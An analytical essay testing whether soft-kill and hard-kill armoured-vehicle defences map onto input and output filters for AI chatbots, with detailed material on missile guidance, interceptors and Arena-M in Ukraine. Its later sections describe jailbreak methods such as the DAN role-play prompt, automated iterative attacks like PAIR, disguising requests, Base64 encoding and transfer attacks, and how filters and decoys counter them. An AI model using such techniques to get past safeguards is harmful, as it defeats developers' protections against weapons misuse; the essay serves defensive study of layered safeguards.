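# Soft-kill and hard-kill defences on armoured vehicles, and input and output filtering of AI models: does the distinction carry over?

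## The analogy stated as an argument

An active protection system on an armoured vehicle detects an incoming anti-tank weapon and acts against it before it hits. Feickert (2016), *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, a report for the US Congress, includes rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank guided missiles among the threats and divides the responses into soft kill and hard kill. A soft-kill measure conceals the vehicle or disrupts the weapon's guidance, but leaves the warhead intact. A hard-kill measure strikes the weapon to destroy or degrade it.

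Companies that offer AI chatbots also guard them at two points, with one filter that checks what the user sends and another that checks what the model answers. The resemblance suggests the argument that blinding an attacker and neutralising a payload are separate jobs, so a developer who does both gains much more than one who gets better at either. Whether the argument holds depends on the details of both the vehicle defences and the AI filters.

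### A missile and a request

A guided missile flying toward a tank carries a warhead, and an operator or on-board sensor keeps correcting its course. The tank's equipment can disrupt those corrections with smoke or jamming, so that the missile misses with its warhead still live, or it can fire something into the missile at close range. The trade site Army Technology makes the same distinction between soft-kill systems, which keep a projectile from targeting the vehicle without intercepting it, and hard-kill systems, which hit the projectile or set it off early.

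Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a chemical weapon. The user's text is the prompt, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as any input, such as text or an image, that an AI system processes to generate an output. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then produces its answer one token at a time. At each step, it calculates which tokens are likely to come next and adds one of them to the text so far. An answer of several paragraphs takes hundreds of steps, and another program can inspect the text after any of them.

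The first obstacle for the user is the model's own training. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, developers give it refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of Claude, which the company trains to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. Refusal training changes how the model itself responds, but it adds no separate program to catch requests the model wrongly accepts.

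Filters are that separate program. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier that reads the prompt and can block it before the model answers. If the prompt passes, the model starts writing, and an output classifier scores the growing answer at each token and can stop it partway. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for pictures, with checks on the request and any image the user supplies, then on the finished picture before the user sees it. Text is harder to filter in one respect, because a chatbot usually shows its answer as it writes. The output classifier has to judge an incomplete answer, and the user may already have read part of it by the time it is stopped.

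### Terms for filters and their failures

A classifier, in this setting, is a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. The filter can let a harmful text through, which is a miss, or block a harmless one, which is a false positive. Anthropic illustrates the boundary with a recipe for mustard and a recipe for mustard gas. Lowering the threshold blocks more requests like the one for mustard gas, but also more chemistry homework. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns customers that its checks may sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a filter could reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything.

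People who want the blocked material look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give content its safeguards should withhold. Some jailbreaks bury the request in a very long prompt, and others just capitalise letters oddly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the word to prompts that get round refusal training, and treats classifiers as a further layer that makes success much harder. Bengio and colleagues apply it to prompts that bypass any kind of safeguard. This section uses the wider sense, because a prompt can defeat the model's training and still have to get past a filter.

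A universal jailbreak is one prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on this kind because of what a non-expert would need to build a weapon. Such a person cannot check the science, so the answers must be reliably correct. The work has many steps, so the method must succeed on nearly all the questions that come up. The answers must also be detailed and specific, because general knowledge is not enough. A trick that extracts one answer out of ten does get past the defence, but on this reasoning it gives a would-be weapon-maker far less than a tenth of what they want.

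Developers measure all this by red-teaming, the authorised attempt to break a system to measure and improve it. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful content. This rate depends on the grading rule and on what counts as an attempt. Sharma and colleagues award points for each match between an answer and a checklist of the details that a harmful answer would contain, so requiring more points for a success lowers the rate without any change in the model. In one of its tests, OpenAI gives the attacker *n* tries and credits the model only if it withstands all of them. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a success rate of 1% per try, but over a hundred independent tries the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

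Defence in depth means stacking several safeguards so that others remain when one fails. Reactor engineers rely on it, and Sharma and colleagues invoke it for their classifiers through the "swiss-cheese" picture of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an attack gets through only where the holes line up. BAE Systems, which makes soft-kill equipment, likewise presents its product as one part of a layered defence.

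*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layer *i* of a defence misses an attack with probability *mᵢ*, and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability *m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ*. Dung and Mai (2025) give an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. One safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If all ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, ten times that of the single safeguard. Bengio and colleagues include the word "independent" in their definition of defence in depth, but layers described as independent may still fail together.

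### The five premises

Written out, the analogy runs as follows.

1. Soft-kill acts on a weapon's guidance, and hard-kill acts on the munition itself.
2. Different threats therefore defeat soft-kill and hard-kill.
3. Input filtering corresponds to soft-kill, and interception of the output corresponds to hard-kill.
4. Different attacks therefore defeat input filters and output filters.
5. Using both filters therefore cuts risk far more than improving either one.

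Premises 1 and 2 concern vehicles, and a military engineer could settle them without knowing anything about AI. Premise 3 links vehicles to AI systems. Premises 4 and 5 concern AI systems and can be tested directly by measurement, so they could be true even if premise 3 were false. For example, two filters might miss different attacks for reasons unrelated to guidance or warheads. The advice to use both would then still hold, with the analogy serving only as an illustration.

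### What would count against each premise

Part of premise 1 is true by definition, since it roughly matches what "soft-kill" and "hard-kill" mean. But real devices may not fit cleanly into the two categories. A laser strong enough to burn out a missile's seeker, for example, would physically damage the missile but defeat it by disabling its guidance. A few such devices would not matter much, but if a large part of the equipment worked that way, the distinction would be too blurred to carry over to anything else.

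The unguided rocket-propelled grenade is the obvious example in support of premise 2. It has no guidance for a jammer to disrupt, and the trade publication Defense Update describes soft-kill as effective mainly against guided missiles. Hard-kill has a different weakness: it carries a limited stock of interceptors, which BAE Systems gives as a reason for fitting soft-kill as well. Evidence of a common cause of failure would count against the premise. Hard-kill devices depend on a sensor to detect the threat, and soft-kill devices often do too. A weapon that the sensor misses would get past both, whatever its guidance or warhead.

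Premise 3 assumes that a filter's position, before or after the model's output, determines whether it acts on the attack's guidance or its payload. This is appealing because an input classifier acts while the attacker is still steering and no harmful text exists yet, whereas an output classifier acts on the harmful text. But an input classifier that blocks a plain request for a nerve-agent recipe, with no trick in it, does so because of what the user wants made. That looks more like recognising a warhead than jamming a signal. The correspondence is doubtful if input classifiers mostly work by subject matter, or if output classifiers respond largely to signs of manipulation, such as an answer in code.

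The two cases also differ in other ways. A missile carries its own warhead, but a user supplies only a prompt and the model writes the harmful part. A missile diverted by soft-kill still comes down somewhere with a live warhead, whereas if a prompt is blocked, the model never writes an answer. No analogy matches in every respect, so these differences are objections only if they change which attacks get through.

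Premise 4 can be tested fairly directly by running both filters over the same harmful cases and counting how many each one catches. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card defines the quantities needed for images, including the share that the prompt check catches and the image check misses, and the share that both miss. If the input filter caught almost nothing that the output filter missed, nearly all the attacks that defeat the output filter would also defeat the input filter, and the premise would fail in the direction that matters most. It would also count against the premise if both filters missed the same cases more often than chance would produce. Such overlap could arise because developers may train both classifiers from the same description of what is harmful, so that a gap in the description becomes a gap in both.

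Premise 4 is nearly certain to be true if it means only that some attacks defeat one filter and not the other, but this weak reading gives little support to premise 5, which makes a quantitative comparison. Let *m* be the share of attacks that the input filter misses, and let *c* be the share of those missed attacks that the output filter also misses. Together, the filters miss *m × c* of all attacks. If a developer instead improves the input filter so that it misses 1/*k* as many attacks, the share missed is *m / k*. Adding the second filter is therefore better only when *c* is smaller than 1/*k*.

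Suppose an input filter misses 10% of attacks. Halving its misses leaves 5%. Adding an output filter with *c* at 10% leaves 1%, the kind of gain described in premise 5. With *c* at 80%, the pair still misses 8%, so the developer would have done better to halve the input filter's misses. If the two filters fail independently, *c* equals the output filter's overall miss rate. Taken at full strength, the tank analogy implies a lower *c* than that. An interceptor can hit the grenade that a jammer cannot affect, so each filter should likewise handle well the attacks that the other misses. Shared weaknesses raise *c*, to as much as 100%.

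Dung and Mai argue similarly, for AI safety research generally, that a safeguard that fails under different conditions from the rest can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails along with them. But the value of *c* depends on the set of attacks, and an attacker who knows about both filters will search for prompts that defeat both. A high *c* against such an attacker would count against premise 5 even if the filters had looked complementary on a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

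If each filter blocks 1% of harmless conversations, the pair blocks between 1% and 2%, depending on how much the blocked conversations overlap. Two filters also use more computing than one. A fair comparison is therefore with a single filter that is allowed the same false-positive rate and the same amount of computing. Premise 5 fails if that single filter does about as well as the pair.

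## How vehicles blind or destroy a missile, and what defeats each method

A soft-kill device works only if the weapon depends on a signal that the device can block or imitate. A hard-kill device has to detect the weapon, reach it in time and have something left to fire. These different requirements make the first two premises plausible. The engineering mostly supports the first, that the methods act on different parts of an attack. The second, that different weapons therefore defeat them, is true of some weapons and false of others, and much depends on the sensors.

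### Breaking the guidance loop

Many anti-tank missiles use semi-automatic command to line of sight (SACLOS), in which a soldier keeps a sight on the tank and the launcher steers the missile.

1. The operator finds the tank in a sight, fires, and keeps the crosshairs on the tank until the missile arrives.
2. A flare burns on the missile's tail, facing back toward the launcher. A sensor aligned with the sight measures how far the flare is from the centre of the operator's view.
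3. The launcher's computer turns that distance into a correction. If the flare is to the left of the line, the missile must steer right.
4. The launcher sends the correction by radio or down a thin wire that the missile unreels, and the missile moves its fins. The launcher then measures again, many times a second.

The launcher therefore relies on the operator for the tank's position and on the flare for the missile's. Even without countermeasures, an operator can lose track of the target at 4 kilometres, the range of the Russian Konkurs missile, according to Feickert.

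Smoke grenades fired from the turret burst into a cloud between the tank and the launcher. An operator who cannot see the tank can only guess where to hold the crosshairs. Thermal sights can see through ordinary smoke, so armies also use mixtures that block infrared. A dazzler, like the one on China's Type 99 tank, also obstructs the operator's view by shining a laser into the sight.

Shtora-1, which the Soviet Army began developing in the late 1980s, interferes with the flare instead. Its infrared lamps shine toward the launcher with light that resembles the flare's but is much stronger, so the launcher's sensor tracks the lamps. Because the lamps are on the tank, close to the centre of the operator's view, the launcher calculates that the missile is almost on course. It sends little correction and the real missile drifts away, even though the operator may still see the tank clearly.

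Shtora-1 also has receivers that warn the crew when a laser is pointing at the tank. The commander presses a button, the turret turns toward the laser, and grenades lay a smoke screen. The manufacturers, who have an interest in a high figure, claimed that the whole system cut the chance of a hit from an old missile such as the American Dragon by a factor of four or five.

Each of these measures suits a particular kind of guidance. Bernard Kempinski and Christopher Murphy of the US Congressional Budget Office, whom Feickert quotes, warned in 2012 that a jammer for millimetre-wave radar, for example, does nothing to an infrared tracker. Even a small change in radio frequency or antenna shape can greatly affect how well a jammer works. US Army officials nevertheless told Feickert that most of the guided anti-tank missiles then in use were highly susceptible to soft-kill. The table shows which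 weapons three of the measures can affect.

| Weapon | Smoke | Lamp that imitates a flare | Radio jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire-guided SACLOS missile | Hides the tank from the operator | Misleads the launcher | No effect |
| Beam-riding missile | Hides the tank from the operator | No effect | No effect |
| Self-guiding infrared missile | Works if it blocks infrared | No effect | No effect |
| Radio-controlled drone | Hides the tank from the camera | No effect | Cuts the link to the pilot |
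| Fibre-optic drone | Hides the tank from the camera | No effect | No effect |
| Unguided rocket | Only before firing | No effect | No effect |

A beam-riding missile, such as the Russian Kornet, follows a laser beam that the launcher projects along the operator's line of sight. The missile uses a sensor in its tail to find its position in the beam and correct its course, and it has no flare for the launcher to follow. The sensor faces backward, so light from a lamp on the tank does not reach it. The operator still has to see the tank, however, and smoke or a dazzler can prevent that.

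A self-guiding missile doesn't depend on its operator after launch. The American Javelin has an infrared seeker in its nose, which the soldier locks onto the tank before firing. The soldier can then take cover, so a dazzler aimed at the launch site would achieve nothing, and the defender has to hide the tank from the seeker.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft with an explosive charge, which a pilot steers by watching the picture from its camera. Most FPV drones send pictures and receive commands by radio, which a jammer can drown out. A fibre-optic drone uses a glass fibre that it unreels as it flies, so it has no radio link to jam. Smoke can still hide the tank, although the pilot may be able to wait for it to thin or approach from another side.

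Against the unguided rocket-propelled grenade, smoke can spoil the gunner's aim before the shot, but soft-kill can do nothing afterwards.

The table also shows that soft-kill measures differ considerably. A fibre-optic drone defeats a jammer, but smoke can still hide a tank from it, so two soft-kill devices can cover each other's gaps much as a soft-kill and a hard-kill device can. The devices need to depend on different things, and the soft/hard label is only a rough guide to whether they do.

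A jammer that disables a warhead's fuse is also an awkward case for premise 1. Kempinski and Murphy list this among the effects soft-kill can have, and it means the weapon reaches its target but does not explode. The jammer interferes with a signal, as soft-kill should, but it disables the payload. Smoke, dazzlers and flare-imitating lamps all act on guidance, so this minority case blurs the definition without making it useless.

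### Hitting the munition

A hard-kill system needs data on where a weapon is and where it is going, but not on how it finds its target. A design bureau in Kolomna, Russia, developed the original Arena system in the 1990s. Its Doppler radar, mounted on the tank's turret, measures an approaching object's speed from the shift in the frequency of its echo. A computer tracks the object and predicts whether it will hit the tank. If so, the computer selects one of 26 charges around the turret. The charge flies out and explodes about 1.5 metres from the threat, throwing fragments into it.

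Israel's Trophy follows a similar sequence but intercepts the missile with a burst of explosively formed penetrators, which are pieces of metal that an explosion shapes and hurls at the target. Both systems must fire automatically because no crew member could react in time. On one version of the Russian T-80 tank, Arena's computer reacts in 0.05 seconds.

Most anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled grenades carry a shaped charge, a block of explosive with a hollow, metal-lined cone at the front. The explosion squeezes the lining, usually copper, into a thin, extremely fast jet that pierces armour. The jet works well only if the explosion starts at the right point behind an undamaged cone and at the right distance from the armour. Fragments from a hard-kill defence can damage the cone, detonate the explosive unevenly, or wreck the missile's body so that it tumbles. They can also set the warhead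 off too early, so that the jet stretches and breaks up before it reaches the tank.

Hard-kill therefore often weakens an attack without fully stopping it. Debris from the missile keeps moving toward the tank at high speed, sometimes with part of the warhead's jet, and the armour has to stop what is left. A heavy tank's armour usually can, but a truck with the same interceptor might not survive.

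A tank shell that carries no explosive is much harder for an interceptor to defeat. This kind of shell, a kinetic penetrator, is a long rod of dense metal that goes through armour by speed alone. It has no fuse to trigger and no cone to deform, so the best an interceptor can do is tilt it, making it strike at an angle and penetrate less. Russia's Afganit system can reportedly do this. The original Arena could not, because it engaged only objects moving at between 70 and 700 metres per second, and penetrators are far faster. The lower limit helped the computer ignore birds, but it would also have excluded most FPV drones, which Arena was not designed to stop.

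A defence also fails if the missile arrives before it can react. According to figures Feickert takes from Kempinski and Murphy, a system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker fires from at least 400 metres away. For the common RPG-7 grenade launcher, the minimum is between 30 and 100 metres. A rocket moving at 300 metres per second covers 90 metres in those 300 milliseconds, so the system can't react in time to an ambush from across a street. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop both weapons even when the attacker fires from within 10 metres.

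Radar clutter, the echoes from buildings, hills and nearby vehicles, can delay detection or create false targets. An enemy's radar jammer can do the same. Kempinski and Murphy point out that contractors' demonstrations showed success in simple encounters with one threat and one vehicle. The demonstrations did not show what happens when many vehicles with overlapping radars face several missiles.

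Steep attacks get past some systems because of where the radars and interceptors point. Drozd, the Soviet system that preceded Arena, covered only the forward 60 degrees of the turret. The Javelin climbs and then dives at the thin armour on top of the tank. Russia's arms exporter released a video of the modernised Arena-M stopping a missile that came from above, but analysts cited by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, observed that the missile came in at a fairly shallow angle. A Javelin fired from long range dives far more steeply.

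An attacker can also deceive a hard-kill system. The Russian RPG-30 launcher fires a small decoy rocket a fraction of a second before the main one, so that the defender uses an interceptor on the decoy. This resembles soft-kill with the roles reversed, because the attacker misleads the sensors that guide the interceptor.

A hard-kill interceptor that sprays fragments can also kill soldiers walking beside the tank, and because it fires automatically, nobody has the chance to warn them. Feickert notes that crews might have to switch the system off near their own infantry or among civilians, and that an enemy could exploit this. This limit applies whatever the incoming weapon, and it can leave the tank without hard-kill protection in city streets, where short-range rockets are most dangerous.

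The Israeli record still suggests that hard-kill works. Hezbollah's guided missiles hit about 50 Merkava tanks in 2006 and penetrated about 20. Israel then began fitting Trophy, and in the 2014 Gaza conflict the analyst Jeffrey White found no confirmed loss of an Israeli tank. White, whom Feickert cites, credited Trophy but also the tanks' armour and probably Israeli tactics. Israel was also fighting a different enemy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the interceptors.

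### Arena-M in Ukraine

In July 2026, Russia sent its first T-72B3A tanks with Arena-M to the front in Ukraine, where the main threat was the FPV drone. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), these tanks lacked the welded cages that Russian crews had put on their vehicles for two years. A Russian company commander had told Izvestia that the system was highly effective on the firing range, but Viktor Murakhovsky, a Russian defence analyst, had criticised the components meant to let Arena-M detect and engage small drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Fails to Adapt Arena-M Active Protection System to Intercept FPV Drones* attributed the problem to the radar.

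The first footage seemed to confirm those doubts, but it is limited evidence. On 24 July, *Russia Deploys Brand-New Arena-M Anti-Drone System on T-72 Tank* (Chiu, 2026) described a Ukrainian drone ramming the back of one of the new tanks and presented this as a failure of the system. The video came from a unit of Ukraine's National Guard, which had an incentive to publish hits, and a clip of one successful drone cannot show how many the tank had shot down earlier.

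A longer video from Ukraine's Border Guard Service gave a different impression. Vranic and Barton, analysts at the defence-intelligence company Janes, concluded in *Russian tank observed for first time likely using Arena-M APS against UAV* that tank number 133 had probably shot down a drone. The blast points upward, as a launch from the turret would, and burning debris lies behind the tank as it drives on. Other drones then appear to have destroyed it. A second tank, number 116, appears to have been destroyed the same way, and the fate of a third is unclear. Janes is not a party to the war, but its analysts had to rely on footage that Ukraine chose to release.

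Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s tank shield shot down seven drones—Ukraine destroyed the tank anyway* (2026) gives the most detailed account, also of Tank 133. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone specialist, spoke with the unit that attacked it. He reported that Arena-M shot down seven drones before its interceptors ran out, and that each vehicle took 15 to 20 drones to destroy. "Unfortunately, it works," he wrote. As a Ukrainian, he has little reason to flatter a Russian system, so his admission deserves more weight than either side's praise of its own equipment. The account still describes only one tank, and the interception that Janes identified is presumably one of the seven.

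Russian and Ukrainian descriptions of the combat record differ sharply in tone. *Танковая "Арена" в новой версии будет очередями бить по роям вражеских дронов* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, says that Arena-M passed its test in the war. It also describes T-90M tanks shooting down large numbers of drones in an exercise, but that was a demonstration by the system's owner. The two combat accounts can both be accurate, because a system can work as designed and shoot down seven drones, then run out of interceptors and leave the crew to lose the tank. The article also claims that only Russia has such systems with combat experience on heavy armour. This is wrong, as its own next paragraph describes Trophy intercepting missiles and rockets in Lebanon.

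Arena-M carries 12 interceptors. Militarnyi's *Russia Working to Increase Number of Interceptor Munitions* reported on 30 August that Russia had begun work on raising this to 36, to be completed around the start of 2027. Российская газета wrote in October that Arena "will get" more than thirty. Ukrainian and Russian sources both describe a plan, so the tanks that fought in July did not have the larger stock.

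The plan may be difficult to carry out. Andrii Tarasenko, a tank historian who spoke to Militarnyi, thinks three times as many of the present interceptors cannot fit. They have to go on the turret because its connection to the hull cannot carry the data they would need, and widening the turret would block the engine cover. They also need heavy brackets to withstand the recoil from the large propellant charge they use to reach fast missiles. Stopping a slow drone takes less force, so Tarasenko suggests a smaller munition made for drones. This would solve the space problem but divide the stock between two kinds of threat.

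LB.ua's *Сирський* (2026) reports that Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, said the country's newest protection systems had shot down 60 to 80% of FPV drones in tests. Syrskyi is an interested party, and test results are weak evidence of how well a system would protect a tank under sustained attack. Even if those rates held in battle, four to eight of every 20 drones would reach the vehicle, and more would get through if the system ran out of interceptors.

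The economics favour the attacker. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, puts the price of a drone at about $500, so 20 drones cost about $10,000, a tiny fraction of the price of a tank. According to Euromaidan Press, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, judged that Arena-M alone could not protect Russian assaults from drones.

This evidence fits poorly with premise 2, which is about kinds of threat, because Arena-M could stop an FPV drone but lost to larger numbers of the same kind. A radio jammer would help by stopping some drones before they used up interceptors. But enough cheap fibre-optic drones would defeat both defences, because the jammer has no effect on them and the interceptors still run out. Smoke might still help, but a tank that stayed in the cloud long enough to outlast 20 pilots could hardly carry out an attack.

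### Missiles that missed and flew on

A missile that loses track of a tank usually hits the ground, but at sea it may keep searching and hit another ship with its warhead intact. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles toward a group of British ships. An Exocet uses its own radar to find a target in the last part of its flight. The warships released chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that return a radar echo, and the missiles turned away from their first target. They then hit *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship with no decoys that was carrying helicopters and supplies, and twelve men died.

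The case clearly supports premise 1. Chaff diverted the missiles but left their warheads intact. Destroying them with a gun or missile would have protected every ship in the group. The case also complicates any count of successes, because a record kept for each warship would list a diverted missile as defeated.

John Schulte compiled a record of anti-ship missile attacks in his 1994 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles in Littoral Warfare*. Missiles hit about a quarter of the time when ships defended themselves, and about two-thirds of the time when ships had defences but did not use them. Decoys and jamming accounted for most of the successful defences, while guns and defensive missiles shot down very few of the attacking missiles.

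The evidence behind this apparently strong result for soft-kill is narrow. Many of the missiles in the record were fired in the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, when Israeli boats repeatedly used chaff and jamming against the same early Soviet design. Ships that defended themselves had also usually noticed the attack in time, so some of their advantage may be due to the warning. When a missile follows a decoy, the guns have nothing to shoot at, so Schulte's totals don't show how well guns would have done against the missiles that decoys failed to fool, which determines how much a second layer adds.

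### Sensors that both methods share

Feickert describes systems in which small radars or optical sensors detect and classify an incoming projectile, and the system then responds with soft-kill, hard-kill or both. Российская газета reports that Trophy failed to detect drones diving at steep angles in Lebanon, and that Israel lost vehicles. The newspaper has an interest in discrediting a rival to Arena, and it adds that a fix reportedly exists but has only been tested. If its account is right, smoke grenades that relied on the same radar would not have fired either.

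Engineers can avoid this weakness, which comes from how they connect the equipment. Shtora-1 takes its warning from laser receivers, while Arena uses radar. If a missile's launcher shines no laser at the tank, Shtora-1's receivers would detect nothing, but Arena's radar could still pick up the missile. Some soft-kill defences need no warning of a particular missile, such as a jammer that runs all the time or smoke that the crew releases before crossing open ground. These can work even when every sensor on the vehicle has failed.

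One defence can interfere with the other even when they use separate sensors. Smoke that blocks infrared hides the tank but also keeps its gunner from seeing the enemy. Radar works through most smoke, but Ukrainian protection systems tend to find drones with cameras, which a thick enough cloud would blind. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US jammers used against roadside bombs disrupted the soldiers' own radios. Feickert raises a similar concern that hard-kill radars may interfere with each other when many vehicles operate close together.

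In such cases soft-kill makes hard-kill more likely to fail, so a larger share of the attacks that get past the first layer also get past the second. A tank crew might do better to use smoke against a distant missile operator and then leave its cameras a clear view of approaching drones, but then only one defence would protect the tank at any moment. Engineers could instead pair the smoke with a radar-guided interceptor, but radar has trouble with small drones. Feickert also notes that older tanks such as the American M-1 Abrams have little spare space or power for more equipment.

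## What counts as guidance and as payload in an attack on an AI model

Premise 3 treats an input filter as soft-kill and an output filter as hard-kill. This holds only if the input filter acts on an attack's guidance and the output filter acts on its payload. Guidance and payload are harder to identify in a conversation than on a missile, and what counts as each also depends on the kind of attack. In a misuse request, the user wants the model to produce something harmful. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf.

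### Who makes the payload

In a misuse attack, the defended model produces the payload, whereas a missile carries its warhead from launch. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters and similar external safeguards, describes a jailbreak in two steps. The attacker writes a prompt *P*, and a judge then compares the model's answer *R* with a harmful goal *G*. The attacker searches for the *P* most likely to produce an *R* that meets the goal. The judge does not assess *P*, so on this definition the harm first appears in *R*.

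An input filter therefore has to predict whether an attack will succeed, because success depends on *R* and the filter reads *P* before *R* exists. The model may refuse an alarming prompt or answer it uselessly, and it may give a dangerous answer to an unremarkable one.

Whether an answer is a payload may depend on who receives it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about how human antibodies recognise viruses. A student might ask it for an exam, while an attacker might ask it as one of several ordinary technical questions that together replace a request the model would refuse. The attacker then assembles the payload outside the system, and no single answer contains it. Wybitul proposes that a classifier sort answers by subject and that the system release the riskier ones only to users with verified credentials, such as a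 post at a research institute. This check has no useful equivalent on a tank, because an incoming warhead is dangerous whoever fired it.

### What blocking a prompt does to the attack

A jailbreak prompt contains something like guidance. In their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the prompt as *P*ⱼ = *T*(*P*ₕ), where *P*ₕ is a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and *T* is whatever the attacker does to disguise it. The judge compares the model's answer with *P*ₕ because *T* may have changed the wording beyond recognition. On this reading, *T* gets the attack past the defences and *P*ₕ specifies the payload.

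Input filters can respond to either part. Wang and colleagues describe filters that measure perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts a text. These filters respond to *T*, because they catch the near-gibberish that some automated attacks add to a prompt, whatever the prompt requests. A classifier that recognises a request for a nerve agent responds to *P*ₕ.

In both cases the filter then keeps the prompt from reaching the model. This ends the attack, whereas a missile that loses its guidance flies on. Blocking a prompt therefore looks more like intercepting a missile at long range than like blinding it. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly describes input-side defences as neutralising jailbreaks before they reach the model. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested six safeguards for AI models that control robots and concluded that earlier intervention intercepts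 sooner. That conclusion is close to true by definition, but the paper does treat early and late filters as interceptors at different distances.

What the attacker does between prompts is much closer to a missile's guidance loop. An attacker who reads the reply to a prompt and then changes the wording is correcting an error, as the launcher of a wire-guided missile does. Some attackers automate this. In PAIR, a method that Wang and colleagues describe, one language model writes the prompts and revises them after reading the target's replies.

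Xu and colleagues list 34 attack methods and mark 24 as needing repeated feedback from the target. One of the other ten is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a ready-made text that tells the model to play a character without rules. Like an unguided rocket, it gives the defender no corrections to disrupt. Attackers can also make these corrections on a different model, whose internal workings they can inspect, and then send the finished prompt to the target, as Luo and Han (2026) describe in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*.

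### Where a defence acts and what it does

The analogy combines two separate questions about a defence, where it acts and what it does. A defence can act on the model's input or its output. Its function can be to deprive the attacker of information or control, or to stop the harm. The table classifies six defences by where they act and what they do.

| | Acts on what goes in | Acts on what comes out |
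|---|---|---|
| **Disrupts guidance** | Rewritten prompt | Uniform refusal message; decoy answer |
| **Stops the harm** | Blocked prompt | Stopped answer; model never taught the dangerous knowledge |

Premise 3 holds only if the blocked prompt is in the top row and the stopped answer is in the bottom row, but both are in the bottom row. Three other defences resemble soft-kill most closely, and two of them act on the output.

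Rewriting the prompt is the input-side defence closest to jamming. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, distinguish detecting a suspicious prompt from transforming it, for example by translating it from English to German and back. The request should survive the translation, but the wording the attack depends on may not. Wong and colleagues cite reductions in attack success of 60 to 80% on standard tests for this kind of rewriting. Like jamming, rewriting leaves the payload intact. It relies on the model's own training to refuse the request once the disguise is gone, so it would do nothing against an undisguised request.

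Some rewriting reveals the attacker's request rather than hiding anything from the attacker. Wong and colleagues also include programs that decode text written in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits. Decoding exposes the request to the model and to any filter that reads it next, so it is more like clearing the attacker's smoke than laying one's own.

When a safeguard blocks something, the system usually replaces the answer with a stock apology. If the apology is the same whichever filter acted and whatever the reason, the attacker learns less about what to change. The wording does not prevent the harm, because the block has already done that, and a developer could make the reply more informative without letting any more harmful text through. A single refusal can therefore occupy two cells of the table, one for the input filter that blocks the prompt and one for the wording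 that limits what the attacker learns.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists other measures of this kind in its taxonomy of attacks. A company can hide the model's probabilities for each token, which some attackers use to measure their progress. It can also limit how many prompts a user may send. That limit acts on the input, so a company can restrict an attacker's feedback at either the input or the output.

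The decoy answer is the best match for soft-kill. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a system that writes answers with the tone of a successful jailbreak but no dangerous content. An automated attack needs a program to score the replies, and if that program scores the decoy as a success, the attack stops searching. Shtora-1's lamps similarly give the launcher a false reading that the missile is on course. Yet the decoy is an output, so the mapping in premise 3 would class it as hard-kill.

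A model that lacks the dangerous knowledge is the hardest case to place. NIST describes removing such material from the training data, and also "unlearning", the attempt to remove knowledge after training. Both take effect before any prompt arrives, and they are in the right-hand column only because they limit what the model can write. In the earlier comparison, the tank has no explosive to put in the missile. NIST warns that cleaning the training data may make a model worse at detecting harmful content, so this defence could weaken a filter built from the same model. Wybitul adds that unlearning denies the knowledge to legitimate researchers as well as attackers.

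### How researchers divide the field

Published taxonomies mostly sort defences by where they are applied. Xu and colleagues use five stages: input filters, instructions placed before the user's prompt, further training, intervention while the model writes, and output filters. Blocking a prompt and stopping an answer are at opposite ends of this list, which makes them look more different than they are.

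Luo and Han use six stages, but they define some of them partly by function. They separate an input guard, which blocks a prompt, from input modification, which changes it, and they divide the output side similarly. They list the classifier WildGuard as both an input guard and an output guard. This is awkward for premise 3, because a smoke grenade cannot double as an interceptor, whereas the same classifier can recognise and block harmful material at either end of the model.

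Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cover 272 studies and classify defences first by function and then by place. The functions are detection, which flags an attack, and mitigation, which intervenes to neutralise it. This division does not match the one between soft-kill and hard-kill, since a tank usually needs to detect a missile before it can use either. It is closer to the division between a radar and the equipment that the radar triggers. A filter that recognises a harmful answer and then stops it both detects and mitigates, which is why Hong and colleagues let one defence carry several labels.

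Wang and colleagues' scheme is the closest to the table above. They classify each safeguard on six separate dimensions, including the stage at which it acts and whether it only analyses the input or also alters it. Blocking a prompt and rewriting it therefore happen at the same stage but differ in what they do to the prompt.

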